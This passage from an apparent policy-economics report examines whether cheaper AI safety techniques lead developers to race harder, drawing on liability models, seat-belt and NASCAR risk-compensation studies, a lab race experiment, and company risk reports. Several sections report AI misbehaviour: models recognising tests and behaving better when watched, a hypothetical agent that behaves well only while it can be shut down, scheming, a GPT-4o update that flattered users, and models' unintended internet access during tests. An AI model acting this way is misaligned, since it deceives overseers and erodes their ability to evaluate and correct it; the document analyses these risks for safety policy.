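The model also partly supports the idea that cautious developers gain less from safety progress. Doubling the safety yield lowers the cumulative hazard by 58% when the companies race for the prize, and by 41% when the prize doesn't reward speed and they are already going slowly. The reduction is larger for the racing companies because they hit their upper limit on research and can't turn the rest of the gain into speed.

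Adding companies reduces the fraction of the danger that each one takes into account and gives each more rivals to beat. The risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each extra company instead adds its own danger, each may do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, with up to five companies.

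### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reaching artificial general intelligence has a positive expected payoff for a firm when there are fewer than a critical number of competitors. Above that number, the expected payoff is negative, but firms still race.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the winner gains 1 if its system is safe and every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe. Winning then has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in eleven, or about 9%. That chance rises with the number of firms, and the critical number is the number of firms at which it passes 9%.

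If the chance of catastrophe reaches 20%, the winner expects to lose 1.2 (0.8 − 2). A firm that stays out while a rival wins with an equally dangerous system expects to lose 2, so it would still rather win. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, told UChicago Harris (2026) that since a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

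Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the outcome safer because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, but above it they make the outcome more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Cheaper safety technology also frees resources, so its effect might depend on the number of firms in a similar way.

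In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a shared loss cancels out of each firm's decision because the firm suffers it whether its own system or its rival's causes it. In the two-developer example, the loss doesn't cancel because the two systems' risks add up, so a developer that pushes less reduces the total. The models therefore differ on whether a developer that holds back removes a danger or merely leaves somebody else to create it.

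Liability can work in either case if it falls only on the developer whose system does the damage. A developer can then avoid the payment by waiting, even if waiting doesn't prevent the catastrophe. In the same paper, each of two firms loses *D* in a catastrophe, and a private liability of 2*D*, their combined loss, is enough to stop them from deploying systems they expect to do more harm than good.

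### Making developers pay

Developers bear some of the cost of unsafe AI even without legal intervention. A developer whose chatbot gives wrong answers loses customers, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is often hard to distinguish from spending on a better product. Fierce competition should therefore lead developers to work hard to prevent many kinds of accident. But the paper argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and it cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

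Voluntary promises do little to change a developer's share of the harm. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties, so a company that broke its promise would owe nothing under it.

A court or a legislature that wanted to raise the share would have to decide how far. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study firms that can deploy a system now or spend a period testing it first. They find that a firm with no rivals chooses the date that is best for society only if

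(harm to others) / (the firm's liability) = (benefit to consumers) / (the firm's profit).

Suppose a safe system would bring its developer a profit of 20 and its customers a benefit of 80, while an unsafe one would do harm of 1,000. The developer receives a fifth of the total benefit, so it should be liable for a fifth of the harm, or 200. Others would then bear 800, which is four times the developer's liability, just as the customers' benefit is four times the developer's profit. If the developer were liable for all the harm, it would hold back some systems that people would be better off having.

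When two firms compete, both may deploy early even if the liability is set correctly, because the first to deploy wins a larger share of the market. Choi and colleagues find this more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because a firm whose system turns out to be safe will then probably face a rival whose system is safe too. Their proposal is to set the liability first and then try to weaken the advantage of moving early. Where governments can't weaken that advantage, Choi and colleagues suggest regulating deployment directly.

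The firms in their model can also withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, and they stay in business to pay for the damage. In the worst catastrophes, a developer could not withdraw the system and would no longer be in business to pay.

### Harm too large to pay for

No company can pay more than it owns, and after human extinction there would be no court to order payment and nobody to receive it. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm can lose at most its own future profits.

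Suppose a company worth 50 units deploys a system with a 9% chance of causing a disaster that humanity survives, with 10 units of harm, and a 1% chance of causing human extinction, with 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 units.

| What the company pays after a survivable disaster | Its expected loss | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 5% |
| The actual harm (10) | 1.4 | 13% |
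| Everything it owns (50) | 5 | 46% |

The 0.5 in the first row comes from the company's own destruction in an extinction. To make the company bear the full expected harm, a court would have to charge it about 116 after a survivable disaster, more than twice what it is worth. In the two-developer example, bearing 13% of a catastrophe's cost would leave the pair at the boundary, adding 10% each. Bearing 46% would hold them to about 5.4% each.

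Very heavy damages for survivable disasters can partly replace the damages that nobody could collect after an extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly argues that penalties for survivable disasters also deter developers from risking extinction, because both come from the same failure of alignment and a developer can't know beforehand which one it is risking. The argument is weaker if the most dangerous systems would probably either work or kill everyone, because courts would then have few survivable disasters to punish.

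A company can't pay damages greater than its assets. Compulsory insurance would address this, because an insurer could pay out more than the company is worth and would charge the company for the risk in advance. But an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay a claim.

The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, so those who expect one have a personal reason to be careful. But the staff of a company with 5,000 employees would be less than a millionth of the people who died, so leaders who don't care about strangers will give the danger far too little weight. A fine for deploying a system without adequate safety tests gives even these leaders a reason to be careful, and a court can collect it before a catastrophe happens.

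## When a technique looks safer than it is

A fine for skipping safety tests protects people only if the tests find the danger. In most of the models so far, developers know exactly how much risk each step brings. Real developers have to estimate the risk and choose their speed based on that estimate, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the actual risk.

### Acting on the wrong number

In the two-developer example, each developer pushes until the extra danger outweighs its better chance of winning. It judges the danger by the risk per unit of push that it believes in, *h*ₚ, which may differ from the actual risk per unit, *h*ₐ. It therefore pushes P/(4θD*h*ₚ), and multiplying by the actual risk per unit gives

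risk each developer adds = P/(4θD) × *h*ₐ/*h*ₚ.

If developers judge the risk correctly, the last fraction is 1 and each adds the usual 2.5%. Suppose a new technique seems to halve the risk per unit of push, from 0.1 to 0.05, but actually cuts it by a quarter, to 0.075. Each developer doubles its push from 0.25 to 0.5 and so adds a risk of 0.075 × 0.5, or 3.75%. This is 50% more than each added before the technique existed. Both developers believe they are still adding 2.5%.

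The table compares this careful pair with the reckless pair, who bear a tenth as much of the harm and push all the way to the performance boundary.

| Actual cut in risk per unit | Cut developers believe in | Risk each careful developer adds | Risk each reckless developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | No technique | 2.5% | 10% |
| Half | Half | 2.5% | 5% |
| A quarter | Half | 3.75% | 7.5% |
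| None | Half | 5% | 10% |
| Half | A quarter | 1.7% | 5% |
| Half | None | 1.25% | 5% |

Overrating a technique does no harm at the boundary. The reckless developers there can't push any harder, so their risk falls by the full quarter. For the careful pair, any overrating raises the risk above 2.5% as long as they stay below the boundary, however good the technique is.

An underrated technique makes careful developers safer. If they think it removes a quarter of the danger when it actually removes half, each adds 1.7%. If they use it while thinking it does nothing, they keep the whole benefit. But a developer that thinks a technique is useless has little reason to pay for it, so the last row probably describes techniques that cost almost nothing or that a regulator requires.

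The size of these effects depends on how quickly extra push loses its value. For the single developer with a *c* of 2, a technique that seemed to halve the danger would lead it to push 41% harder instead of twice as hard. If the technique actually removed only a quarter of the danger, risk would rise by about 6% instead of 50%.

Rivals may also disagree about how much danger a technique removes. Suppose the first developer thinks it removes half and the second correctly thinks it removes a quarter. The first then pushes 0.48 and the second 0.32. Together they add a 6% risk, compared with 5% if both had been right and 7.5% if both had been wrong.

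The mistaken developer wins 60% of the time, and the benefit of its extra wins exactly offsets its share of the extra danger. Its better-informed rival faces the same danger but wins less often, so it ends up worse off. This kind of competition therefore does little to eliminate overconfidence.

### Fixing the faults that people can see

A hypothetical company sells an AI agent that handles other firms' payments. The first version sometimes pays the wrong supplier, so few firms buy it. Safety researchers fix the fault, sales grow, and the company spends the extra revenue on a much more powerful version. Customers who have seen years of correct payments trust the new version with tasks well beyond paying invoices.

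The powerful version may have a fault that the weak one could not have had. For example, it might behave well only while people can shut it down. Fixing the payment errors did not address this fault, but without the fix the company would have had no profitable product and might never have built the powerful version.

Some people in AI safety conclude from cases like this that safety research can do harm. Companies would hold back a very powerful system mainly because customers won't pay for a product that fails badly and because the people in charge don't want to die. Safety research weakens both reasons. Since companies ignore most of the harm to others, they will accept more risk than is good for everyone. Research that brings the risk just below what they will accept could lead them to release a system that does more harm than good on average.

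The danger is greatest if safety is hard and all-or-nothing. Suppose a powerful system is safe only once researchers have solved 100 problems. Going from 20 solved problems to 30 leaves that system as dangerous as before, though it may help weaker systems sell. Solving the last five makes the powerful system safe. If each solution instead removes a little of the danger, the early ones help too.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives some support to the all-or-nothing picture. It lists ways safety techniques can fail, including protection that works only up to a certain level of capability and protection that fails when capability jumps suddenly. It also points out that very different techniques may fail for the same reason.

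Developers can easily overrate a combination of safeguards that fail for the same reasons. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. But if a shared weakness makes them miss the same actions, they will together miss 10%, ten times what a developer who assumed independence would expect.

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among its limitations and warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues more broadly that the most dangerous systems often look competent while they weaken people's scepticism. A record without visible failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it is the record a company is most likely to have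 when it decides to release a powerful system.

### Reasons to do the research anyway

Whether such research makes released systems safer depends partly on how companies decide when to release them. If a company releases a system as soon as it is 99% reliable, better research leads to an earlier release, but the system is still 99% reliable. If the company weighs reliability against speed and price, the released system will be somewhat more reliable. Researchers disagree mainly about how far reliability outweighs everything else, and they have relied more on intuition than on measurement.

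Another defence appeals to *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open. People can stop a research programme that turns out to be harmful, but they can't quickly build up one they neglected for years. Critics reply that stopping is hard because people who earn their living from a line of research will resist closing it, and outsiders may not know enough to overrule them.

Research also corrects mistaken beliefs. If the careful developers learned that their technique removed only a quarter of the danger, they would reduce their push from 0.5 to 0.33, and the risk each adds would fall from 3.75% back to 2.5%, even though the technology itself would be no safer. An engineer who traces a small fault to its cause may discover that the same cause could produce a large one.

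Redwood Research counts this kind of evidence as a way to improve the tradeoff itself. A developer that has it can hold back more when its models are likely to be *scheming* (hiding aims the developer would reject) and less when scheming is unlikely. Redwood Research also expects the evidence to be confusing enough for developers to partly discredit it.

Safety researchers inside a company may have a similar influence, because their colleagues will take worrying signs more seriously. They may even make the company look less safe if they watch for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. But a respected safety team can also reassure investors and regulators about a system that the team cannot make safe.

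The case against safety research is strongest when the research makes weak systems profitable, companies would not have done it themselves, and it doesn't carry over to stronger systems. Much work on visible faults doesn't meet the second condition, because a company that is losing customers to a fault will pay to fix it. Outside researchers who fix the fault first add little benefit or danger, apart from making both arrive sooner.

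### Satisfying other people

A company may know that a technique is weak and still choose it because it satisfies the people pressuring the company. Redwood Research's safety-usefulness model fits such cases poorly, because the company is looking for the least burdensome way to satisfy them.

Suppose a regulator will accept either of two precautions. A warning message takes away 2 units of usefulness and lowers risk by 1 percentage point. A monitoring system takes away 5 units and lowers risk by 6 points. The company chooses the warning because it takes away less usefulness. If researchers improve monitoring so that it takes away only 3 units, the company still chooses the warning, and the improvement has no effect. The company would switch only if monitoring took away less than 2 units.

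According to Redwood Research, the source of the pressure affects what a company gets away with:

- **Staff.** Employees with hasty opinions about safety lead the company towards whatever quietens internal criticism.
- **Outside assessors.** They need arguments that seem reasonable to an important audience, so they concentrate on the dangers they can explain to it, and the company does the same.
- **Lawmakers.** They have to name precautions in advance and prefer those that an inspector can verify, while companies lobby to change the list.

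A legal limit on the probability of catastrophe would avoid some of this, because a company could meet it in whatever way gave up the least. Redwood Research doubts that such a limit would work. It expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and a government that believed the risk was that high would take far more drastic action. If a company then passed a much stricter limit, the assessment would probably be inaccurate. The percentages are one researcher's expectation, but even a smaller gap between the limit and the true risk would create a temptation to understate the risk.

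Companies may also change the standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could significantly help an attacker to AI that could stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the narrower definition reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to the same harm. He also expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous without crossing one. Safety then depends on the company's judgement at the time, which the thresholds were supposed to replace.

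Redwood Research favours techniques that still work when a company isn't very sincere about them. Its example is *AI control*, which is meant to prevent harm even when a model is trying to cause it. Outsiders can test this more reliably than a model's aims. A reader replied that models are getting better at hacking and might defeat many of these safeguards, so a test the safeguards pass this year may be weak evidence that they will work on next year's models.

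### Three assessments that were too favourable

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released the update because the results of the company's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users.

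The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused the problem. It did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It then added tests for sycophancy and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The failure is a good example of learning from visible faults because it was easy to discover and quick to reverse, but few people would expect to be able to correct a catastrophe in the same way.

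Anthropic's mistake went unnoticed for longer. In February 2026 the company rated the risk of its models contributing to chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because it had found that its filters for dangerous biological content had not covered conversations with outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time.

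Anthropic later used one of its own models to search the conversations, and staff read the flagged ones that they couldn't attribute to Anthropic's own teams or to deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The February rating was still too favourable because it assumed protection that wasn't there. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

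In the same August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it was less certain of them. Mowshowitz questioned Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because it had overlooked models' unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

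Anthropic published these admissions itself, and The Next Web found nothing comparable from any competitor. The admissions don't show that Anthropic is worse at judging safety than its rivals, because a company that never looked for such gaps could keep its favourable rating.

The third assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. Among other objections, METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

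Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It put the central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it observes or expects twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra, who works at METR and was writing in a personal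 capacity, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

This kind of error affects the case for restraint even if every safety technique works as well as its developer thinks. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on safety research keeping pace with capability research, and a company that underestimates how much its capability research has sped up will overestimate how well safety is keeping up.

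## What has been observed in road traffic, experiments and AI companies

Even a company that judges its techniques correctly has to choose between more safety and more speed. In the models, it weighs danger against reward and adjusts its choice when either one changes. Economists have spent fifty years testing a similar assumption about drivers, who can use a safer car to reduce their own danger or to drive faster.

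### Seat belts

In the 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineers' estimates implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. In 1975, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had offset nearly all of this benefit. Figures over time suggested that deaths inside cars had fallen, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had risen.

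Peltzman's explanation was that drivers trade safety for "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, models this trade-off. Intensity equals the quality of the car's safety features multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts, and the driver maximises intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident. The driver's best choice is a 50% risk, however good the safety features are, so doubling their quality doubles intensity and leaves the risk unchanged. Trammell's model of a lone laboratory also finds that better safety technology leaves risk unchanged. Both results depend on the formula chosen, and a driver with other preferences might keep part of the safety gain.

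Critics soon challenged Peltzman's evidence. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) used data that Peltzman had left out and concluded that the safety standards did reduce deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the devices' direct benefits seemed to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his original study "a primitive piece of work" that a student would have to redo today. He still thinks drivers offset safety rules, and says the remaining dispute is about how much they do so.

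American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, which gave later researchers a better test. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed all fifty states and Washington, D.C., from 1983 to 1997. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die as belt use rises.

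Cohen and Einav allowed for lasting differences between states and looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. They found that each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year inside cars, while the link with deaths outside cars was too weak to distinguish from chance. A simple comparison does show more deaths outside cars in places with higher belt use, but this may be because people are more likely to wear a belt where driving is dangerous.

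These results do not rule out a partial offset. In one version of the calculation, the best estimate is that extra deaths outside cars offset about an eighth of the lives saved inside them, with a margin of error from zero to roughly two fifths. In another version, deaths outside cars fell slightly.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside cars, and the main calculations again showed no effect on people outside them. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, switching from a weaker law to a stronger one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the calculation. The evidence is therefore strong against a complete offset but weaker against a small one.

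Drivers may have responded more strongly to other safety devices. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object to how most researchers study road safety. Crash tests can measure how well a belt protects a dummy, but not how fast people choose to drive. Police reports cover only drivers who crashed, so they leave out everyone who avoided an accident by driving carefully. Maheshri and Winston think statewide totals can avoid these problems, but only for the few questions where laws happened to change in a useful way.

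Research on AI has similar gaps. A laboratory test of a safety technique, like a crash test, measures the direct effect on a system that somebody else has chosen. Lists of AI accidents are incomplete in much the same way as police reports, because they leave out the systems that companies delayed or never built.

### Racing drivers

Racing drivers are a closer match for AI companies than ordinary drivers are, because they compete for a prize. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, using race and accident records from 1972 to 1993. Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that he and Nesbit could in effect compare "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions" as cars became safer.

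Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports a study in which a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Accidents rose, but injuries did not. A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 races between 1994 and 2013. In it, a 10% improvement in safety raised recklessness by as much as 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014).

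These figures can be compared with the AI models if "10% safer" means that each accident is 10% less likely to injure someone, and if accidents rise in proportion to recklessness. With Sobel and Nesbit's figure, injuries then fall by 8.2% (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918), so more reckless driving cancels about 18% of the gain. With Maness's higher figure, it cancels about 34%, similar to the quarter to a third that competition cancels in Gan's model when safety research becomes more productive.

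In the formula for a single developer, *c* measures how quickly extra push loses its value, and a *c* of 1 means that safer technology leaves risk unchanged. The two NASCAR results correspond to *c* values of about 5 and 3. For Formula One drivers, *c* seems to have been closer to 1. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

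Some of the increase in accidents may have happened because drivers and crews were still getting used to the new car. Before NASCAR introduced the safer car in 2007, Nesbit told Jayski's *Study* (2007) that accidents would probably rise at first for this reason. Nesbit expected the crash rate to stay higher afterwards, but anyone studying a period that includes the changeover could wrongly attribute some of the early accidents to recklessness.

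A racing driver also bears much of the danger personally, unlike an AI company. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews in greater danger. A device that protects only the driver can make reckless driving safer for the driver while increasing the danger to everyone else. Similarly, a safeguard that kept AI agents from damaging their developer's own computers might make the developer more willing to let them operate on other people's.

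### An experimental race

Researchers can set the level of danger in a laboratory race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, reports an experiment in which people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

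Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and then won would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round. The last two columns give each player's expected earnings, calculated from the rules, for a race of average length (nine rounds).

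| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

People facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than people facing a 60% maximum, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Participants who chose riskier gambles in a separate measure of risk appetite were no more likely than others to choose Unsafe.

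This is evidence against strong risk compensation. Lowering the maximum chance of a setback from 90% to 60% is like using a technique that removes a third of the danger from every Unsafe choice. With the 90% maximum, a participant with the average record who won the race had a 51% chance of a setback. People in the 60% group could have run the same risk by choosing Unsafe about 85% of the time. They chose it 56% of the time, about as often as the 90% group, so their risk was about a third lower.

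When the maximum risk was 10%, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but their risk was still only about 6%. Even choosing Unsafe in every round could not have cancelled the safety gain, because the rules capped the risk at 10%. The comparison is less reliable because the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. Once the analysis adjusted for such differences, the remaining effect of the maximum risk was too small to distinguish from chance.

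Players responded much less than game theory predicted. The researchers worked out the equilibria for players limited to four simple strategies, such as always choosing Unsafe or copying the rival's last move. When the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, the only equilibrium has both players start with Safe and then copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. When the maximum is 60%, both choose Unsafe throughout. Making the technology safer should therefore have raised the chance of a setback from zero to 60%, an even sharper reversal than those in Stafford and colleagues' model. Nothing like this happened, and the researchers had to assume that players' choices were very noisy to bring their model close to the data.

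The rules may partly explain why the danger mattered so little, because they gave players in every group almost the same incentive to edge ahead. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player needs only one Unsafe choice to finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that choice would raise expected earnings from 59 units to about 109 if the maximum risk was 10%, 103 if it was 60% and 99 if it was 90%.

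Participants responded more clearly to each other's choices. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The effect of race position is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. By the published coefficients, participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and caution that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

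If companies behave like these participants, the main danger is that one company's carelessness spreads to others, and a safety technique would help most if it kept the first company from being careless. But people playing once for a few pounds may respond less to danger than a company with analysts and years to plan. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

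The researchers also kept the alignment tax the same for every group: a player who chose Safe gave up half a step and 1.4 units of pay. To test cheaper safety, they could let Safe move a player forward by one and a quarter steps. Each person in the experiment saw only one level of maximum risk. To test risk compensation more directly, the researchers could lower that level halfway through a race, so that the same people experienced both.

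### What companies say they would do about rivals

AI companies have also said publicly how a rival's behaviour might affect their own. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI later described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, on a page introducing a separate document about its legal duties.

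The clause has four conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet if a second careless system adds little to the danger of the first. Suppose a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe because criminals might use it to make a weapon. If OpenAI's system had equally weak safeguards but the same criminals could do no more with it than with the rival's, the risk would stay at about 5%. If each system instead had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping human control, the combined risk would be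 9.75%, almost twice as high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and the two-developer example differ on much the same point.

Whether the clause applies depends on what a rival releases, so cheaper safety technology could make it less likely to apply. A rival that can afford good safeguards is less likely to release a system without them, and OpenAI would then have no reason under the clause to weaken its own. This would add to the direct benefit of the technology. But the clause covers only the level of safeguards, so it doesn't stop a company from using a cheaper safeguard to release a more powerful model sooner.

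### Release decisions

Releases are only weak evidence of whether companies do this. OpenAI released ChatGPT widely after training it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that also made the product better. OpenAI might have released it widely because it seemed safer, because people liked using it, or both.

By contrast, the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after the flattering GPT-4o update gave it a new reason to hold a model back. But OpenAI added them in response to an embarrassing failure, not because testing had become cheaper.

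None of these studies or cases measures how an AI company's risk-taking changes when safety becomes cheaper. Direct evidence is limited even on the broader question of whether competition makes developers less careful, according to *Falling Behind*.

### How to measure the response

To measure how much a new safety technique lowers risk, a researcher would need to know what a company had planned to release before the technique arrived and what it released afterwards. Suppose a company plans an AI agent that will carry out 100 million tasks a year and take a harmful action in 10 of every million, or 1,000 in all. A cheaper monitoring system then halves the rate. If the company sticks to its plan, the agent will take 500 harmful actions. If the company decides the agent is now safe enough to offer to more customers, and the agent carries out 160 million tasks, it will take 800. The extra tasks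 add back 300 of the 500 harmful actions that monitoring would have prevented, or 60% of the reduction.

The company's plans would have to be on record before the technique arrived, because afterwards it could say that it had always meant to serve more customers. The record should also include models that the company delayed, restricted or cancelled, since omitting them would hide its caution, just as police reports omit careful drivers who never crash.

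A simple comparison between companies could mislead in the same way as the early seat-belt studies. The companies with the most powerful models have the most reason to invest in safety, so heavy safety spending would be correlated with dangerous systems even if the spending made no one less careful. A better comparison would use a technique that became cheaper for some companies before others, for reasons unrelated to their plans. For example, a monitoring method might at first work with only one kind of model, much as belt laws at first applied only in some states. Competition would still complicate the comparison, because a company without the technique might speed up to keep pace with a rival that had it.

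Researchers would also have to follow the companies long enough to see whether any change in behavior lasts. Building Speed recounts that when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40%, but only for six weeks. Road deaths returned to their old level within two years. A company might likewise be cautious with an unfamiliar technique at first and relax once the technique had worked for a while.

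Catastrophes are too rare to count, so researchers would have to count smaller, more common failures instead, such as harmful actions by an agent. They would also have to use outside estimates of each model's capabilities and safeguards. Companies already hold much of the other information, including internal launch dates, the computing power they give to safety work and the reasons they record for approving a release. An evaluator working inside several companies could collect this information in the same form from each and publish only the combined result, which would reveal less to rivals than a report on any one company.

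## Whether limits on speed preserve the gains from cheaper safety

If developers turn safety gains into speed, a rule that stops them from speeding up should preserve the gains. In the two-developer example, halving the risk per unit of push led the careful pair to push 0.5 instead of 0.25, which left the total risk at about 5%. If a regulator had capped their push at 0.25, the risk would have fallen to 2.5%.

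Suppose the regulator limits risk instead of speed, and lets each developer add at most 2%. Each developer pushes 0.2 before the breakthrough and 0.4 after it, and the total risk is 4% both times. The breakthrough leads to more powerful systems but no extra safety, unless the regulator also tightens the limit.

### One rule for every company

Gan compares three racing companies with the same companies under a rule that makes them all devote the same share of computing power to capability research. The best rule, meaning the one that gives the companies the highest joint payoff, cuts that share from 50% to 0.06% and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the best rule would lower it to about 4%.

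The rule is so strict because companies acting together lose nothing to one another by waiting, and they count all the danger to themselves. They accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate, whereas a racing company accepts it only if the reduction is at least 8.3%.

The table shows what happens to the risk under different rules when safety research becomes more productive.

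| Safety yield (baseline = 1) | Racing | Research frozen at 50% | Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | Best common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
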